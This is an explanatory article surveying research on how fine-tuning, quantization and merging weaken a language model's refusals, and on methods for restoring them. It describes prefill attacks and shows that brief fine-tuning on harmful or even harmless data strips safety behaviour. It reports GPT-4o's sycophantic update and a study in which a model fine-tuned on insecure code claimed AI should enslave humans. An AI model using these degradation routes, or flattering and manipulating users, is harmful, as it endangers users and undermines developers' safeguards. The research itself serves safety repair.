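# Restoring safety in a language model after fine-tuning, quantization or merging has degraded it

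## What counts as restoring a model's safety, and why not go back to the earlier model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint can train the model further, compress it or combine it with another model. Each of these operations changes the weights and can weaken the safe behaviour the developer trained in, even when it is done for an unrelated purpose. Realignment is any procedure that tries to restore that behaviour.

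### Where safe behaviour comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it language and general knowledge, including knowledge of how to do harmful things. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. In preference training, the last stage, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. The good answers used in instruction tuning come from people or existing models, and the rewards in preference training cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

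Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, when developers include harmful requests among the examples and reward the model for declining them. The checkpoint at the end of this process is called the aligned checkpoint. "Aligned" here means only that the model has had safety training, and such models still answer some harmful requests. If a later change weakens the safe behaviour, the result is called a compromised model.

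### How later changes weaken it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with database queries. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the dataset's answers more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix. Either way, the training objective depends only on the requests and answers in the dataset. If the dataset has no refusals, nothing in the objective preserves the model's refusals.

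Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's refusals, as training on harmful answers does. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data still left the share at 52.7%, so screening the data gives only partial protection. The training was harsh, since the same 100 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 13 points. With LoRA instead, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

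Milder figures, from fine-tuning that did improve the target skill, come from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. They trained three open models on three harmless tasks and measured the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully:

| Model | Aligned checkpoint | After database queries | After maths problems | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
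| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

For comparison, 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs took the same Llama model to 95.5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that LoRA training on maths problems weakens safety substantially, though less than harmful data does.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why fine-tuning on maths or summaries can affect refusals. An aligned model tends to refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers to such requests teaches it to answer where it would have declined, and this change can spread to requests that really are harmful. Whether it spreads depends on how much the training data requires the model to change, and on whether the model can fit that data through a narrow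 shortcut instead. Wang and colleagues showed this with data they built for the purpose, so their result is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than that it explains every case in the table.

Quantization changes the weights without any training. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) defines it as mapping the weights from a high-precision format, such as 16-bit numbers, to a lower-precision one, such as 8-bit integers, so that the model needs far less memory. Each weight moves to a nearby value that the smaller format can represent. The individual errors are tiny, but there are billions of them, and together they can break some refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that broke were the ones the full-precision model had held most weakly. The usual quality checks can miss this. *Safety-Preserving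 PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that quantization methods try to reproduce the original network's numbers closely, which does not show whether refusals survive, and that a model can lose its safeguards while still predicting ordinary text well. Compression also sometimes strengthens the tendency to refuse, according to *Silent Alarm* (2026).

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, again without training. The simplest version is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, the merged model has weights

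(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

with α between 0 and 1. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why this works at all. Two models that started from the same pre-trained checkpoint have moved only a short way from it, and each weight still plays the same part in both. For a plain average, the extra loss is at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve, so models that lie close together merge well. Average two networks that trained from separate random starts and the result is usually useless. But a merge that preserves the skills someone tested can still lose refusals that nobody tested. If one ingredient has lost its refusals, the average takes in part of the weight change that removed them.

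### Three measurements of success

The standard measure of damage is the attack success rate, or ASR. Take a set of harmful requests, put each to the model, and compute

ASR = (requests that the model answers harmfully) / (all requests in the set).

Two common sets of harmful requests are HEx-PHI, with 330 requests in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, and AdvBench, with 520. The hard part is deciding which answers count as harmful. A simple method, which Wang and colleagues use to compute ASR, is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. Guo and colleagues instead have another language model judge whether each answer is unsafe. A judge can also grade the answers. Alongside ASR, Wang and colleagues report a harmfulness score, which is the model's average grade on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal)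 to 5 (explicit harmful assistance).

Phrase-matching and judge models disagree often enough to matter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both methods, and the verdicts conflicted on 9,653 of them. In 92% of the conflicts, the answer contained no refusal phrase, yet the judge model rated it safe. Such answers include those that change the subject or give a warning, and phrase-matching counts them all as failures. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a model may refuse less often yet write less harmful text when it does answer, or keep its explicit refusals while its remaining answers become more harmful.

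Two judges can give the same model different attack success rates (ASRs). On HEx-PHI, Guo and colleagues report an ASR of 6.2% for the untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Guo and colleagues report the lower figure, 7.3% against 12.1%. An ASR is therefore best compared with others from the same paper.

The sensible target for a repair is the aligned checkpoint's own ASR, which is seldom zero. In the table above, a repaired Mistral model with an ASR of 20% would be slightly safer than the original, while a repaired Llama model with the same ASR would be far from restored. Lee and colleagues left Mistral out of their experiments because the undamaged model explicitly refused only 16–18% of AdvBench requests, so there was very little refusal to restore. A developer may want a model that is safer than the original, but that is new safety training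 and a poor standard for judging a repair.

The second measurement is utility, which is how well the model performs on the task it was fine-tuned for and on general benchmarks such as MMLU. A repair can destroy utility while improving safety, so the safety figure alone can mislead. *TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) tested RESTA, a method that adds a safety vector (the weights of a safe model minus those of a matched unsafe one) to a model's weights. It applied RESTA at a range of strengths to two models, one trained on harmful answers and one trained to summarise dialogues. As the strength increased, the harmful model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the summariser's score on its own task fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

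The third is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A model that declines everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR is weak evidence of restored safety unless the model has also been tested on harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded alarmingly, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The result should again be compared with the aligned checkpoint's, since aligned models already refuse some of these prompts.

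A repair succeeds when the attack success rate (ASR) returns to the aligned checkpoint's level, utility stays at the fine-tuned model's level, and over-refusal does not rise. Many papers report only the first two.

### Lost refusals and changed values

A model can do well on all three measurements and still be unsafe. ASR measures only how a model responds to harmful requests, so it doesn't detect harmful answers to innocent questions.

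Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that these two faults can occur separately. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model generally still refused explicit harmful requests. But on a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing, which complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad change on harmless ones.

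We can call the first fault changed values and the second lost refusals, without claiming anything about what a model wants. The distinction matters for repair because training the model on refusals, the obvious remedy for lost refusals, does not directly address changed values. If a model recommends something dangerous to a person who asked about being bored, there was nothing in the question to refuse. Detecting changed values takes a different test, in which the questions are harmless and open-ended and a judge looks for harmful content in the answers. Guo, Zhang, Li and their colleagues measure safety by the answers to harmful requests, so a good result on their tests is evidence about refusals only.

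### Going back to the earlier checkpoint

The simplest repair is to discard the compromised model and go back to the earlier aligned checkpoint. This restores the original weights, so refusals, values and over-refusal all return to their earlier levels, and there is no repair strength to tune.

OpenAI went back to an earlier model in April 2025. It had released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version in full, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a short post, *Sycophancy in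 GPT‑4o*, and gave a fuller account on 2 May.

The tests missed the fault in this case because it was closer to changed values than to lost refusals. OpenAI says that the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on direct harms by malicious users. No pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, the other automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that held sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

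Rollback suited OpenAI because it still had the old version, could switch its users to it, and could do without the update for a while. It did have to give up the better use of memory and fresher data that the update had also aimed for. Others would lose the main improvement they changed the model to get. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries, its score on that task rose from 26.4 to 98.3, and rolling back would return it to 26.4. Companies that sell fine-tuning train a model on each customer's data and serve the result, so going back to the original would mean delivering nothing. Li and colleagues add that repeating the full safety training for each customer would cost too much. Rolling back a quantized model raises a similar problem, because the earlier model needed too much memory.

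Going back to an earlier model is not always possible. A developer may have kept only the latest weights, or someone may have merged several models and lost track of which ones they used. The model may also have come from a stranger. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who strip a model of its safety training and publish it on an open platform, and argues that a company should realign an untrusted model before deploying it. Such a model is often derived from one that anyone can download, but the person who needs the repair has to rely on the publisher's claim about which one it was.

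### What a repair has to trust

Even when rollback is unsuitable, the old checkpoint may be useful as a guide. Every repair requires some standard of safe behaviour, and most take it from a reference, which is something outside the compromised model that the repairer trusts to be uncorrupted. Methods differ greatly in how much reference material they require.

The reference with the strictest requirements is a set of aligned weights. In the setting that Lee and colleagues study, the defender has both the original and the compromised checkpoint but has never seen the data that caused the damage. Subtracting one checkpoint from the other gives the exact change in every weight, and the defender can then undo all of it, part of it, or only the part that seems to affect safety. The two models must have the same architecture and a common starting point, for the reason that Song and Zheng give about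 merging. Some methods also need a calibration set, a small dataset that helps to decide which weights to change.

Repairing a model with an aligned teacher's outputs is less demanding, because the repairer needs answers from a trustworthy model but not its weights. The teacher can therefore have a different design or be available only through a company's paid interface. Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions, had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each, and drew their repair data from these pairs. A teacher that is still available can respond to any new prompt the repairer thinks of, including prompts on which the compromised model has just failed, but its mistakes also pass into the repair.

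Repair with trusted data requires even less, only a fixed collection of requests with safe answers, or with both a safe and an unsafe answer to each. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* uses public preference datasets of this kind, which anyone can download regardless of the damaged model's history, though the model lost some utility under the paper's strongest repair method. The repairer has to trust whoever assembled the collection, and has no teacher to consult about kinds of harm it leaves out.

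In the most limited case, the repairer has only the compromised model and must work with whatever safe behaviour it still shows or can be made to show. Without the aligned checkpoint or a record of its scores, the repairer also doesn't know the model's original ASR, so the best available target is the ASR of a comparable model.

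## Is the safe behaviour erased or only overridden?

Whether a compromised model can be repaired using only the model itself depends on what fine-tuning does to its refusal mechanism. If fine-tuning leaves the mechanism in place but stops it from acting, a small correction may reactivate it. If fine-tuning destroys the mechanism, the repairer has to teach the model safety again or copy it from another model.

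### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a request, a model has to represent it as harmful, and that representation has to make refusing more likely than answering. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points out that a model can stop refusing while still recognizing that a request is harmful.

Lee and colleagues tested whether six aligned models still internally distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones after harmful fine-tuning. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to make this distinction using each aligned model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute from a prompt. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned model. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models almost never refused,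 but the probe still scored between 0.750 and 0.995.

Models learn what harmful requests look like mainly in pre-training, and fine-tuning does not remove that knowledge, so this separation is mostly not a sign that safety training survived. Three pre-trained models without any safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, scoring 0.907–0.944 against 0.946–0.976 for their aligned versions.

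A further test looked at the step from recognition to refusal. Lee and colleagues ran the aligned and compromised models side by side on the same text and, at one layer, overwrote the compromised model's hidden state with the aligned model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this at about layer 15 of 32 brought refusals back, while a hidden state taken from a harmless prompt did not. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal, but the earlier ones no longer gave them the hidden state that leads to one. (This division is not fixed: when the researchers froze the early layers and repeated the attack, the damage moved higher up.)

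### Safety masked by a new skill

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that safety survives, in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. Their main examples were two small models from DeepSeek's R1 series, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. These answered 33% and 45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

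The researchers first changed only the prompt, adding a few demonstrations. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 17% and 23% in the two models, and on AdvBench they fell from 29% to 1% in both. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 11 points. Since safety rose as reasoning fell, the researchers guessed that the reasoning habit was suppressing refusals, and tested this by removing part of it. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the input it receives. They then took the top 40% of weights on reasoning problems, excluded any that were also in the top 30% on safety data, and deleted those that remained on the list. Both models became clearly safer, while deleting a random 20% of weights made no difference.

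The repair, SafeReAct, uses the pruned model as a teacher for the full one:

1. Give the pruned model harmful prompts, each with a reminder not to produce harmful content, and record its hidden states at every fifth layer.
2. Train LoRA adapters in the full model so that its hidden states on the same prompts, without the reminder, move towards the recorded ones.
3. At the same time, penalise any change in its hidden states on about 1,000 reasoning problems.

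At step t of T, the training loss is α(1 − t/2T)·L_align + α(t/2T)·L_retain, where L_align measures the distance from the pruned model, L_retain measures the distance from the original reasoning model, and α is a constant. The weight on safety starts at α and falls to α/2, where it equals the weight on reasoning. Training takes 300 steps on one GPU and uses harmful prompts and ordinary task data, with no need for an aligned checkpoint or safe answers. The table compares this method with SafeChain, which retrains on 50,000 safe worked answers and takes more than ten times as much compute. All figures in the table are percentages.

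| Model | Harmful answers before | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain | Maths score before | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B | 33 | 0 | 27 | 88 | 87 | 63 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 45 | 1 | 8 | 92 | 91 | 71 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43 | 0 | 9 | 93 | 91 | 79 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 23 | 0 | 7 | 94 | 94 | 81 |

SafeReAct also cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. The medical model scored 3 points lower on medical questions. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts were 3–4%, compared with 2–3% before. The near-zero rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers used the pruned model's score on JailbreakBench to choose how much to prune, and the table reports results on the same test.

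The repair clearly works, but it's less clear that it revives an old safety mechanism. Li, Si and colleagues note that the R1 models, unlike OpenThinker, did not start from aligned ones. If so, they had little safety training to mask, yet they recovered just as well. The repair may instead draw on knowledge of harm from pre-training, which Lee and colleagues found in models without safety training. This is good news for anyone repairing a model, because it means the method doesn't depend on the model's history.

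### The shape of the loss on harmful text

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion from a different measurement. A model's loss on a text is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. They computed the loss on each of 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, and correlated the two sets of losses. A correlation of 1 means that the texts with the highest loss before fine-tuning still have the highest loss afterwards, and that the differences in loss between texts keep the same proportions.

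With LoRA, the correlation on harmful text was 0.992–0.995 in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With full fine-tuning it was 0.852–0.990. On other kinds of text, including code and medical questions, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86, so the result for harmful text was not just an effect of unfamiliar material. The paper's 2025 preprint gives lower correlations for two more models, 0.771 for Mistral 7B and 0.799 for Gemma 2. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it.

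The correlation alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. The LoRA models that scored above 0.99 answered 21–26% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from at most 1.4%, so the correlation hardly changes even when a model refuses far less often. It is also unaffected by any change that lowers the loss on every text equally. The better evidence is that a small, well-chosen change to the weights restores refusals.

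The aim of their repair is to raise the loss on harmful text while letting the loss on the task data rise by no more than 0.1. Near the current weights, a change Δ alters the task loss by approximately

gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the slope of the task loss and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends in each direction. The repair moves the weights along

Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

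where ∇L_harm is the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step wherever the task loss bends sharply and lengthens it wherever the task loss is flat. The formula comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model would change if some of its training examples counted for more or less. The repair goes as follows:

1. Restrict the change to the LoRA weights, because H for the whole model would be far too large to compute.
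2. Take small trial steps on batches of harmful and task data. For each one, record the step and how much the slope changed. About ten such pairs are enough for L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to approximate H⁻¹.
3. Compute ∇L_harm on 50 other harmful examples, multiply it by the approximate H⁻¹, and scale the result to a fixed length.
4. Add it to the weights, with a slight pull towards zero to prevent overcorrection.
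5. Repeat the whole procedure three times, at about seven minutes a round on one GPU.

The procedure never uses the aligned weights. After LoRA fine-tuning, it reduced harmful answers to 0–3%. It worked less well after full fine-tuning, where harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama 2 7B. The curvature matters a great deal. On Llama 3.1 8B, simply pushing up the harmful loss raised it much further than the repair did, but left harmful answers at 24.5% and cut the score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, from 51.8 to 30.5.

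### Safety training that was shallow from the start

Both studies treat the original safe behaviour as something substantial that fine-tuning overrides. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the behaviour was limited from the start, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

The aligned Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained version, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. A model trained on enough ordinary text will usually continue such an opening as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by making these openings likely and changing little else.

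To see whether it does, they compared the aligned and pre-trained models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. They attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised through the reward signal.

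When researchers fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The predictions for the first tokens changed most. In another experiment, they penalised changes to the predictions for the first five tokens during the same kind of training, and the ASR ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. That result is hard to explain unless the safe behaviour depends mostly on those few tokens, which also explains why the damage comes so quickly.

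The undamaged model has the same weakness. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling five harmful tokens gave an ASR of 42.1% on the aligned Llama 2. A repair can therefore restore a model's original ASR on plain requests and still leave it easy to break. Qi and colleagues reduced this weakness by training on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The five-token attack then succeeded 2.8% of the time, and the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also stayed safer after harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety.

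Shallowness seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that presenting preference data in stages suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and that the gain continues deep into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models also recognise harm deep into an answer. If one inserts the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into a harmful answer, the model's hidden states at those tokens indicate harm more clearly the further the answer has gone.

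### Finishing what safety training left undone

Training concentrates on the first tokens because the training signal fades along the answer, according to Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many positions, while the last tokens bring corrections only from their own positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, so training has little left to correct.

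To find where safety training stopped short, Bach and colleagues looked for base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the pre-trained ("base") model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does at a given point in an answer. They counted more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, 45 against 30 at the start of an answer and 35 against 25 later on. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because any two models that differ will each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, and most of the tokens found here were punctuation and formatting.

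An intervention gives stronger support. While Llama 3.1 8B was writing, the researchers lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a four-token prefill attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Running two models for every answer is expensive, so their repair, targeted completion, trains the effect into the weights. It has two parts:

- The model learns to imitate an artificial teacher whose token scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the pre-trained model's. This exaggerates whatever safety training changed.
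- In 330 harmful examples, a penalty pushes down the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position.

The curvature study and this one report the same figures for the damaged models, so their results are easy to compare. These are the percentages of AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully:

| Model | Aligned checkpoint | After LoRA fine-tuning | After curvature repair | After targeted completion |
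|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Targeted completion is slightly better overall, but it needs both the aligned and the pre-trained model as references, while the curvature repair needs only data. The difference between them is clearer under prefill attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, these attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time before the damage and 78.4% after it. The curvature repair reduced this to 63.0%, and targeted completion to 44.5%. Targeted completion therefore made the model about as safe as the original, but its safety was no deeper, which is disappointing for a method meant to complete the model's alignment.

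### The pull back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that further training tends to return a model to its pre-training behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, because a token given probability p takes −log₂ p bits (three bits for a probability of 1/8). Training a model to predict several datasets is therefore the same as training it to compress them all with limited capacity, and the best use of that capacity favours the largest dataset. They consider a model trained on pre-training data D₁, then on a much smaller safety dataset D₂, and then fine-tuned on a dataset that is smaller still. They prove that, as the fine-tuning data grows, the model gets worse at compressing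 both earlier datasets, but its compression of the safety data worsens faster, by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If there was 10,000 times as much pre-training data as safety data, safety should degrade roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers name as its main weakness. It also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, when in practice it learns them one after another.

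Their experiments support this. In one, they saved checkpoints during instruction tuning and found that training a later checkpoint back towards an earlier one always gave a lower loss than training forwards, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). In another, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models (the sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training.

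Elasticity implies that a repair built from a few hundred examples will wear off quickly under further fine-tuning, even if the new data is harmless. In one example, from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), safety training lowered a model's score on a harmfulness scale to 0.09, and fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then raised it to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's safety training, scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

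It is less clear whether more repair data would help. The theorem implies that a larger safety dataset makes safe behaviour harder to remove by later fine-tuning. Llama's result fits that, but in Ji and colleagues' own experiment the models with more safe training lost their safe behaviour faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to more thoroughly aligned models having moved further from their stable pre-trained state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the pull back towards that state should also depend on how narrow a range of answers the model was trained to give.

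### Which account fits which damage

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pre-training gives a model lasting knowledge of what is harmful and what refusals look like. Safety training adds a fairly thin connection between the two, so the connection is easy to break and to rebuild.

The masking account fits models that have had long training in a new skill, such as reasoning or medicine, and repairing these has a good chance of working even without trusted weights. The shallow account best fits a short burst of training on harmful examples, which mainly changes the opening tokens. Light LoRA training on ordinary instructions fits either account, and both repairs tested on it worked. After full fine-tuning, the curvature repair still left 10–23% harmful answers, so some of the connection may be gone, and trusted weights or data become more valuable. Elasticity is mainly about what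 happens after the repair, so it matters most for a model that someone will train further.

None of these experiments covers quantization or merging, and none tests for changed values. Most of the models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest are two reasoning models that SafeReAct repaired, with 32 billion each. If the tendency to revert towards pre-training keeps growing with model size, as it did up to 7 billion parameters, repairs to much larger models may wear off sooner than these results suggest.

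## Can mixing in the aligned model's weights bring safety back?

If the aligned checkpoint still exists, the simplest repair short of going back to it is to average it with the fine-tuned model. Each weight in the result is

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned checkpoint + λ × fine-tuned model,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is a full rollback, and at λ = 1 it leaves the fine-tuned model as it was. An equivalent form is

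merged weights = aligned checkpoint + λ × (fine-tuned model − aligned checkpoint),

which shows that the repair keeps every change that fine-tuning made but shrinks them all by the same factor. With LoRA, that just means multiplying the learned addition to each weight matrix by λ. The repairer needs both sets of weights, but no data and no further training.

### Why the two models need a common ancestor

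Like any merge, this average relies on each weight having the same role in both models. Separately trained networks don't meet this condition because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose the first neuron in one network responds to dates and the second to names, while in another network it is the other way round. Averaging the networks gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both dates and names, and detect neither well.

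The standard measure of this problem is the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) defines it as the highest loss anywhere on the straight line between models A and B, minus the average of their own losses:

max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

If the loss barrier between two models is near zero, every mixture of their weights performs about as well as the originals. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that there is often a severe barrier at the midpoint between independently trained models. Barriers are usually low when the models share the early part of their training, or when someone has reordered one model's neurons to match the other's. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) used reordering to connect separately trained networks, but the method failed on networks that were still early in training.

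A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the aligned checkpoint, so its neurons normally still match. But a shared start does not guarantee a low barrier, as *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) points out. The repairer must also confirm that the start was shared. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, recommend two checks before merging a LoRA adapter (the set of learned additions, often published separately from the model). The adapter should belong to the right base model, and it should change the weights by more than a trivial amount. Two of the four Mistral adapters they considered failed this audit.

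A low barrier on ordinary text prediction does not guarantee that the merged model will refuse.

### When both behaviours survive

A toy example shows what has to be true for the average to keep both safety and skill. Let two numbers describe each model, the first for refusal strength and the second for task skill. The aligned checkpoint is (1.0, 0.0) and the fine-tuned model is (0.2, 1.0). With λ = 0.5, the merged model is

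(0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2, 0.5 × 0.0 + 0.5 × 1.0) = (0.6, 0.5).

If a model needs a refusal strength of 0.5 to refuse reliably and a skill of 0.4 to do its task, this model does both. If each behaviour needs 0.7, it does neither, and no other λ allows both. Refusal strength is 1 − 0.8λ and skill is λ, so the task requires λ to be at least 0.7, while refusing requires it to be at most 0.375. In general, if refusing needs strength r and the task needs skill s, a suitable λ exists only when r + 0.8s ≤ 1.

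Real models do seem to keep refusing harmful requests when their weights change slightly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four aligned models in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. Close to the aligned weights, the models stayed as safe as before. Further out, safety collapsed almost all at once, while general ability declined gradually from the start. They call the region where safety holds the safety basin. To restore safety, then, the merged model only has to return to somewhere inside the basin, not all the way to the aligned checkpoint.

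According to *AsFT* (2025), however, the basin is wide along the direction of safety training but narrow along the directions in which harmful data pushes the weights. How much of the fine-tuned model a merge can safely keep therefore depends on the fine-tuning data.

### Averaging the whole model

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the plain average on three aligned models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Computer vision researchers had already used this average, called WiSE-FT, but not to preserve safety. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four harmless tasks: reasoning step by step, answering patients' medical questions, writing code and calling software tools. They ran each combination three times and averaged the results. They used the WildGuard classifier to judge the models' answers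 to AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

They tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the task. Safety played no part in the choice. The aligned checkpoints answered 1.2%, 0.0% and 9.1% of HEx-PHI's requests harmfully, in the order above. These are the percentages after fine-tuning and after merging:

| Task | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, merged | Gemma, fine-tuned | Gemma, merged | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, merged |
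|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical | 38.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tools | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

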